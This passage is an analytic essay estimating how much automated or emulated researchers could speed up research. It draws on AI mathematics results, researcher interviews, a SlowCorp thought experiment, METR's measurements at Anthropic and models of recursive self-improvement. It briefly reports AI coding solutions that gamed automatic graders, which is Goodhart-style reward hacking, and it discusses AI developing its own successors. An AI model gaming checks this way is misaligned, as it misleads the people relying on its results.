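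His review of human expertise raises a different difficulty for a mind on its own, which is that experts recognise situations because they have met many like them. In one of his examples, a firefighter ordered his crew out of a burning house just before the floor collapsed. He didn't know there was a fire in the basement, but the room was too hot and too quiet for an ordinary kitchen fire.

Practice builds this kind of skill only if people find out how well they did. Sotala cites James Shanteau's list of professions, in which mathematicians, physicists, chess masters and weather forecasters perform well, while clinical psychologists, stockbrokers and parole officers perform badly. A mathematician working alone for fifty subjective years can still discover that a proof fails, but someone who spends that time on a theory of ageing, with no new experiments, gets no such correction and might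 only become more confident.

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, applies this to AI. He expects that AI systems that automate AI research inside a data centre will not quickly become good at everything else. They need practice, and for most tasks the records they would need don't exist. People have written a great deal about negotiating or running a company, but hardly anyone has recorded the work step by step. Learning more from each example doesn't help when there are no examples. He also doesn't think the systems could simulate the practice, because they couldn't tell whether they were improving at a task they didn't yet understand, and because nobody knows what customers want until the customers choose.

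The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being good when people aim at it. Reed gives the example of a test of AI programmers in which human maintainers would have rejected almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accepted. He makes an exception for coding, where the text is the work itself.

The argument is weaker against a copied human researcher, who would start with a whole career of practice. Copies could also practise with each other. Reed describes planning for weeks for a twelve-hour board game, but his plans failed within five minutes of play. At a thousand times human speed, the game would take 43 seconds, and a group of copies could play 2,000 games in a day. They would get very good at beating one another but might still lose to Reed's friends, depending on how much of the difficulty comes from the rules and how much from the opponents. Reed admits that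 his claims are bombastic, and he offers examples rather than measurements. His claims are most convincing where success depends on what other people will do.

### Mathematics

Mathematics needs no experiments, and AI systems have recently produced a lot of it. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. OpenAI claims full solutions for 63 percent of the 372 families and solutions to special cases for another 27 percent. It says the average result took the equivalent of three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. If the failed attempts took as long, the 4,000 attempts took about 12,000 hours in total, or about 32 hours for each result.

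Leech and colleagues report that 42 percent of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* puts the share at about a third, perhaps because it counts differently. For more than half of the results, readers had only the written argument. A Lean check shows that a proof establishes the statement in the code, but someone still has to confirm that this statement matches the original problem. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues knew of nobody who had done so.

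Within a day of releasing 722 manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The company revised 14 more to correct problems in proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

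Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports the reactions of outside mathematicians. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be right or repairable, but he also expects errors, possibly serious ones, in some of the proofs that weren't checked in Lean. He wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve as well. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University thought some of the writing was so bad that he would probably have deleted it if a stranger had emailed it to him. Another mathematician's colleague couldn't understand the paper on one of his favourite problems.

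A Lean proof and a written proof may not match. In September, OpenAI announced that its model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge later showed that the Lean proof does not correspond to the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen still thinks the Lean code solves the problem. OpenAI suggests its models may have found two different proofs.

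The most famous result came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture with consequences for the distribution of prime numbers. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later. Experts had already written and vetted a formal version of the hypothesis, so the communities didn't have to worry about whether the code stated the right problem. Several independent programs then checked the proof. Rubinstein (2026) ran his own checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* and found no errors.

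The proof also settles one of the October claims, that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part greater than 7/8. The Riemann Hypothesis implies this, so the claim is true whether or not OpenAI's argument for it is correct.

Understanding a proof takes longer than checking it. Rubinstein has used AI to help draft a 265-page guide to the proof, but the guide still depends on thirteen hypotheses it doesn't prove. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge acknowledging that he was releasing the argument before he had mastered much of the mathematics around it. In his letter, which thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* reproduces in part, he credits Claude with outpacing him near the end. But Alpöge had chosen which two ideas to combine and where to apply them, so Claude did not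 produce the proof alone.

OpenAI's model also proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, rests on sound mathematics. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that a committee of five physicists accepted the proof in November without claiming to understand it fully. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, doubts that it will change how physicists work, since they already trusted the theory. This fits Kelly's view, because the proof took a great deal of reasoning but only confirmed what experiments had already led people to believe, and revealed no new fact about particles.

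Witten's other comment supports the thought experiment. The proof builds on work from the 1980s by Tadeusz Balaban, whose programme was very complicated but had no obvious obstacles. Witten believes that "if there had been ten Balabans", the proof would have been finished by the 1990s. He was speaking loosely, but this is close to what the thought experiment proposes. Copies are best suited to this kind of work, where the route is known and there is a lot to do.

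These results show that machines can make rapid progress on problems that can be solved by thought alone and whose solutions a computer can check. They don't show how much faster a human-like mind could make such progress, because these systems don't think as people do and may find different problems hard. Skill at these problems may also not carry over to other work. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that a model could prove the Riemann Hypothesis and still struggle to plan a wedding.

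*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) tested agents on open questions from researchers' unpublished work, with much less impressive results. Agents using Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering on two questions, but those researchers rejected both results. A run with a different model on one of the questions ended similarly. Two cases are very few, and the models were older than the ones that produced the autumn's proofs. Still, Sotala's account of feedback would predict the contrast, because an agent can find out for itself whether its program runs but can't use a program to find out whether its finding is worth having.

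### Thinking for centuries

A fast mind also has to remain able to think well throughout the time it experiences. To do thirty years of research in three weeks, each copy would have to run at 520 times human speed and would live through thirty subjective years, the length of an ordinary career. At a thousand times human speed, three weeks last 57 years. Endurance becomes seriously doubtful at higher speeds, since three weeks last 575 years at ten thousand times human speed and more than 57,000 years at a million times.

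Isolation could cause trouble sooner. In the Mars-500 experiment, which ended in 2011, six men spent 520 days sealed in a mock spacecraft in Moscow. A mind running at a thousand times human speed would experience 520 days in twelve and a half hours. Over its 57 years, it would receive only three weeks of news and new research from outside.

Memory would become a problem too, because a faithful emulation of a human brain would forget as humans do. It could keep notes, but if it wrote one 500-word page per subjective day, it would have about 21 million pages after 57,000 years. Reading them all at four words a second would take more than eighty years without a break.

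Hanson's expectation that ems become inflexible within a few subjective centuries is a guess, since nobody has lived that long. If people become set in their ways because their cells age, an emulation could leave out the ageing, but if the cause is experience itself, as habits build on one another and become harder to change, the emulation would have the same problem. Large programs also become harder to change over time, even on new hardware, because each change has to fit all the earlier ones.

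Company would relieve the loneliness. It need not reduce how much is learned, because the companions can also be colleagues. But on a fixed amount of hardware, ten minds would each run at a tenth of the speed of one. Copies of one person might make dull company, because they would have the same memories and tell the same stories. Copies of different people would take up no more hardware, but they would not stop one another from aging.

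A mind that takes every seventh year off loses a seventh of its working life and forgets some of what it knew, although at a thousand times human speed the year off lasts under nine hours of ordinary time. An owner can also pause an emulation during a long wait, which spares it the boredom, but it learns nothing while paused. If experience causes the inflexibility, neither time off nor a pause will reverse it.

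Restarting from a younger saved copy restores the flexibility, but the new copy has to study its predecessor's results, and there is more to study each time. Suppose each copy works for a hundred subjective years before its owner replaces it, and it takes a month to learn what earlier copies discovered in a year. After *n* copies, the series has produced

$$1{,}200\left[1-\left(\tfrac{11}{12}\right)^n\right]$$

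years' worth of research.

| Copies in succession | Subjective years lived | Years' worth of research |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 500 | 423 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 697 |
| 20 | 2,000 | 989 |
| 50 | 5,000 | 1,185 |

The loss is modest for the first few centuries, but the total cannot reach 1,200 years, because by then a copy would spend its whole life studying earlier work. Specialists who each learn only part of that work could go further. A copy that starts from a later save could too, since it has less to relearn, but it has fewer flexible years left. Written notes leave out the feel for a subject that comes from working on it, so the new copy would have to develop that again.

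A fresh start also frees the new copy from its predecessor's fixed ideas, as happened with Lyu and colleagues' coding agents. In *That Alien Message*, scientists regularly give part of the data to bright students who have never seen it, to see whether they come up with anything new.

The civilisation in the story doesn't depend on long-lived minds. For most of the half-billion years, nine people at a time run the Earth while everyone else lies frozen. A hundred million people serve in turn, which comes to about 45 years each.

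## Estimates of the total speed-up

A company that replaced each of its researchers with thirty copies, each running at thirty times human speed, would have 900 times as much thinking at work as before. Suppose the parallelization exponent *λ* is 0.5, near the middle of the published range. Thirty times as many researchers then count as about 5.5 times as many, and with the thirtyfold speed, the company's thinking counts as about 164 times what it was. Suppose also that 5 percent of the time its projects used to take went on things that don't speed up, such as waiting for experiments. By Amdahl's law, the company works

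$$\frac{1}{0.05 + 0.95/164} \approx 18$$

times as fast. At that rate, thirty years of research would take about 20 months. If 20 percent of the original time can't be sped up, the company works only about five times as fast, and thirty years of research would take about six years.

| Share of time that doesn't speed up | *λ* = 0 | *λ* = 0.5 | *λ* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 164 | 900 |
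| 1% | 23 | 62 | 90 |
| 5% | 12 | 18 | 20 |
| 20% | 4.4 | 4.9 | 5.0 |

The total speed-up depends most on the share that doesn't speed up. In the 5 percent case, thinking takes only 0.6 percent of the original time, so the company spends nine-tenths of its time waiting. Doubling the number of copies would raise the speed-up from 17.9 to 18.5, while halving the waiting would raise it to about 32. The exponent becomes important only when the share falls to about one percent or less. Finishing thirty years of research in three weeks would need a share below 0.08 percent even if *λ* were 1, which allows nine days of waiting in thirty years.

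This share is also hard to measure, because people do other work while they wait and copies might find ways to wait less. Forethought's range of −0.2 to 0 for *θ*, which sets how tight the bottleneck is, gives a similar result for AI research. With 164 times as much thought, research would run 7 to 13 times as fast.

### What five AI researchers expected

*Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (Forethought, 2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five researchers, all current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewer asked them to imagine thirty copies of everyone at their company, thinking thirty times as fast, with enough extra computers to run them, while the computing power for experiments and training kept growing at its recent rate. The researchers estimated how much sooner one of their own past projects would have finished, and how long the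 copies would need for progress that would normally take several years.

The next table converts their answers into speed-up factors.

| Researcher | One past project | 3 to 5 years of progress | 10 years | 30 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 to 2.5 | 3 |
| Second | 2 to 10 | 3.3 | – | – |
| Third | 8 to 11, possibly far more | – | – | 20 |
| Fourth | 10 | 10 | 2.5 to 3.3 | – |
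| Fifth | – | 3 | 5 to 10 | – |

Forethought's summary is that the overall pace would be 2 to 20 times faster, although the first researcher's estimate for three years is just below that range. In the worked example, the total speed-up is 2 if half of the original time was spent on work that doesn't get faster, and 20 if about 4 percent was.

Most of the researchers said the main constraint was how long experiments take to run. One said experiments already had to queue for computers, so more thinking would not help enormously. They disagreed much more about how far the copies could get with the same computers. The first researcher thought running experiments at a smaller scale wherever possible would speed them up by 5 percent, while the third thought it would make them ten times as fast. The third also guessed better allocation of people and computers could speed up whole projects by a factor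 of 10 to 100. The fifth estimated that speed-up at 5 percent.

Small experiments are promising because most of the time they take goes into writing code, which fast copies could do very quickly. However, some techniques work only at large scale. One researcher gave the example of training a model on people's ratings of its answers, which works on GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might do nothing for the much smaller GPT-2. Copies that experimented only on small models could have missed this technique.

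The researchers also expected the speed-up to change over time, but they disagreed about the direction. The first and fifth expected it to grow as the copies get further ahead, while the fourth expected it to shrink from ten to about three. One expected the copies to run out of easy improvements, after which further progress would need more computing power. Another expected a discovery as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, within three to ten years. The exploratory work that leads to such discoveries should benefit a lot from extra thinking.

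The second researcher listed four technical improvements that would each make experiments twice as fast. Together they would make experiments sixteen times as fast if they are independent, but the researcher expected five years of progress to take 18 months. These estimates may still be consistent, since human researchers would find some of the same improvements during those five years.

Five people are a very small sample, and the interviewer found them through professional contacts. Forethought thinks their views best represent researchers who expect AI to advance quickly. The script may have lowered their estimates, because the interviewer mentioned being curious about bottlenecks before they had estimated anything, then asked for more bottlenecks after they answered questions about the past project and the overall pace. The interviews also took place before AI agents did much of the engineering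 at the researchers' companies. Their reasons are therefore more useful than their numbers, especially in showing that the dispute is more about how much computing power researchers now waste than about whether computing power limits research.

### Three imaginary companies

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (Greenblatt and Lifland, 2025) estimates the gain from fast copies by comparing three hypothetical companies that use the same total amount of computing power to improve AI algorithms. The comparison draws on people's experience of being short of time and staff, since they have little experience of a laboratory whose researchers think a hundred times as fast.

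| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | median of a leading AI company | a leading AI company after rapid hiring | the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing power, in chip-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

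NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company of the near future, and AutomatedCorp represents the same company after AI has taken over its research. Its AI copies work at 50 times human speed, so 50 subjective years pass for them in each calendar year. In one subjective year, ten million chips therefore do only as much computing as 200,000 chips do in a calendar year. The figure of 50 includes a factor of three for working around the clock, so the copies think at most about 17 times as fast as a person.

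Greenblatt and Lifland think NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp did in its week. They argue that AutomatedCorp's advantage over NormalCorp is at least as great as NormalCorp's over SlowCorp, so AutomatedCorp should progress at least about 10 times as fast as NormalCorp. Their best guess is 20 times. Anyone who thinks SlowCorp would struggle badly but AutomatedCorp would gain little has to explain why human thinking speed is special.

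The steps are deliberately unequal. Staff falls only fivefold from NormalCorp to SlowCorp but rises fiftyfold to AutomatedCorp, because extra people add less and less. With a *λ* of 0.7 for the smaller step and 0.3 for the larger, each change in staff changes the amount of effective thinking about threefold. Combined with the fiftyfold change in time, each step changes it by a factor of about 160, almost exactly as in the worked example. By Amdahl's law, and leaving aside the better researchers, a speed-up of 20 means that about 4 percent of NormalCorp's time doesn't speed up, and a speed-up of 10 means that about 9 percent doesn't.

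But research can lose much more from slow thinking than it gains from fast thinking. Suppose a project spends half of its time on thought and half waiting for computers. It would take about 25 times as long if everyone thought 50 times as slowly, but it would finish less than twice as fast if everyone thought 50 times as fast. The loss and the gain are equal only if *θ* is 0, and both are then sevenfold if thought and computing power count equally. So we can't use the comparison with SlowCorp to work out how tight the bottleneck is, because we would have to assume the answer first.

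Greenblatt and Lifland discuss a version of this objection in which a farmer with a hundredth of the water would harvest far less wheat, but a hundred times the water would hardly help. A company that divides its money sensibly between staff and computers might be in the same position. They reply that the computing power used in AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet, an image-recognition program of 2012, so the present mix is unlikely to be the one point where neither input is scarce. They add that companies can't buy faster employees at any price, so they can't have balanced thinking speed against computing power. The second reply is stronger, because the first has the same problem as Forethought's case against bottlenecks. The largest models grew along with the computers, so the number of experiments near the size of those models did not grow ten-million-fold.

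Greenblatt and Lifland also imagine aliens who think at one-fiftieth of human speed and have the same computers as humans. Aliens who doubted that thinking faster would help them would be wrong, because human laboratories already show what thinking at human speed can do. Since we don't know whether we are in the aliens' position, Greenblatt and Lifland conclude that we should expect the next fiftyfold increase to help us about as much as the first would help the aliens.

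We aren't quite that ignorant, however. The aliens would find that their computers finished each experiment long before they had planned the next one, whereas one researcher in the Forethought interviews said that experiments were queuing. Greenblatt and Lifland accept that such observations could matter but doubt that anyone can be confident without experiments that vary the amount of labor. A queue can also be misleading, because some of the experiments in it may not be worth running.

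Critics have also objected that SlowCorp would fail mostly because today's methods don't suit it. It has 625,000 chips per researcher but only a week, and large training runs take much longer. If AI research had grown up with so few people and so little time, companies would have built training runs that finish in a day and automated much of the work of choosing settings. SlowCorp would still be slower than NormalCorp, but not nearly as badly off as it seems. The trouble that unsuitable methods cause SlowCorp is not evidence about AutomatedCorp, which would also start with unsuitable methods but have decades of subjective time to replace them.

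A very short deadline causes similar trouble, because a person starting a new project might spend most of a week getting familiar with it. Greenblatt and Lifland agree that cutting the deadline from a year to a week is probably harsher than cutting it from fifty years to one, and suggest giving SlowCorp two weeks to compensate.

Short deadlines also limit computing, because ten times as many chips rarely finish a training run ten times as fast. If SlowCorp instead had 200,000 chips and its staff worked one four-hour day each year for fifty years, it would have about as many working hours and the same total computing power, but it would probably achieve much more. The authors tell readers to ignore this difference, which one can do by imagining that SlowCorp's chips are each 50 times as fast as normal ones, instead of 50 times as numerous. This makes the comparison fair but less useful, since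 hardly anyone has an intuition about a laboratory with a week to work and chips 50 times as fast as any that exist.

Even if they are right about the factor of 20, AutomatedCorp would make only about a year's worth of algorithmic progress in three weeks. They don't assume it could keep up that pace as improvements became harder to find. They conclude that such a start would probably lead to at least three years of overall AI progress within a year.

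### Measurements at Anthropic

AI companies are beginning to measure how much AI speeds up their own research. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. The company's model Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from less than one percent in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "leading" means Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. As of September, the company had found no sustained doubling of progress due to AI.

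The most detailed later figures are in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on models, staff and computing power. They measured progress by Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score.

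Since October 2025, this score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of it. If so, AI alone would have made the score rise about 1.7 times as fast as before, which is compatible with Anthropic's finding in September.

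The estimate depends a good deal on the method. Other reasonable choices in the analysis give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, Bot Mutiny reports, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. The index also covers tasks that are easy to check, where AI tends to improve fastest, and the years before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*. Outsiders can't resolve these doubts because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended this as a way to avoid showing competitors how to go faster. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research but says it is hard to say exactly how much.

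Test scores can also rise faster for reasons unrelated to AI researchers. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A good idea from a human researcher can therefore affect test scores in a similar way to faster research.

Anthropic's employees think AI helps them far more than the test scores suggest. The Indian Express reports that those using its most capable internal model estimated, on average, that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the figure for the model they had used a few months earlier. If that were accurate and had applied all year, a pace of 1.9 would mean that nearly half of the original work hadn't sped up at all. But the figure comes from informal polls and interviews,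 and people may count work they wouldn't have bothered to do without AI. The best models also didn't exist for much of the year, so their effect on progress may not show yet.

Some of the gap comes from agents waiting for people. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* describes an Anthropic study in which agents spent about 80 percent of their session time waiting for human input. The share of interactive sessions that people spent setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10 to 22 percent between autumn 2025 and spring 2026. The Decoder reports that human code review had become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

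This is why Anthropic's experience is only a partial test of the thought experiment. As in Demirer and colleagues' study, people still did part of the job, and most of the waiting would disappear if copies did all of it. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training without human help. Full replacement should therefore speed up research by more than a factor of two. But the measurements can't show how much more, because experiments may become the next limit once people no longer slow the work. METR found no convincing evidence of major bottlenecks over the next year, but that finding applies to research at about twice its old pace. At 20 times that pace, even a delay that nobody notices today could take up most of the time.

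### Whether gains lead to further gains

All of these estimates treat the speed-up as fixed, but copies that do AI research might make themselves cheaper, faster or more capable. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* sets out when such gains would keep progress accelerating without any growth in human staff or computing power. Let *A* be algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when researchers can train an equally capable model with half the computing power. Suppose that a one percent rise in *A* directly changes the rate at which researchers add to *A* by *a* percent. It also makes AI more capable by *c* percent, and each percent of extra capability raises the rate by a further *b* percent. Progress accelerates if

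$$a + bc > 1.$$

The threshold is 1 because a constant growth rate requires the yearly additions to *A* to grow in proportion to *A* itself. In older industries, such as farming and semiconductors, *a* is well below 1 because improvements get harder to find. For example, if *a* is 0.4, *c* is 0.8 and *b* is 0.5, the total is 0.8, and progress slows unless people add more staff or computers. If *b* is 1 instead, the total is 1.2, and progress speeds up even without these additions.

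The paper measures AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index and estimates that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. The actual gain since coding agents appeared is about 9 percent per point, according to a rough calculation from engineers' reports. At that rate, a ten-point rise would multiply productivity by 2.4, but self-sustaining acceleration needs a factor of 4.

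However, the gain per point seems to be growing, and the paper appeared in September 2026, before METR's report. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) calculates from METR's results that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors, may be less than a year away. He calls this a naive extrapolation and allows that the estimates could be wrong. His caution seems right because the estimates differ so widely.

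Acceleration can also start and then stop, which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls a "growth spurt". Suppose training a model involves two necessary processes, each using half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduces the computing power for that process to zero, training still needs half as much as before, and AI can't reduce it further. Improvements can also reach a natural limit. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast on that chip.

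A faster-growing economy could keep the process going by paying for more computers. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes this effect in a model where research in one sector helps research in others. Growth becomes explosive when the combined feedback through technology and the economy outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation where AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors, growth becomes infinite within six years. The infinity is a property of the model, as it is with Solomonoff's 11 years. Six years would be extraordinarily fast for an economy, but it is about a hundred times as long as three weeks.

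Over three weeks, feedback from its own progress would help the company in the worked example much only if it shortened the wait for experiments. At 18 times the normal pace, the company would make about a year's progress in that time. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that algorithmic progress cuts the computing power needed to train an equally capable model to a third each year. If running the copies also cost a third as much, the company could have ninety copies of each researcher instead of thirty, but its speed-up would rise only from 17.9 to 18.7. If the same progress also made experiments three times as fast, the speed-up would rise to about 50. The copies would have to keep learning from experiments of the same size, instead of using the savings to train larger models.
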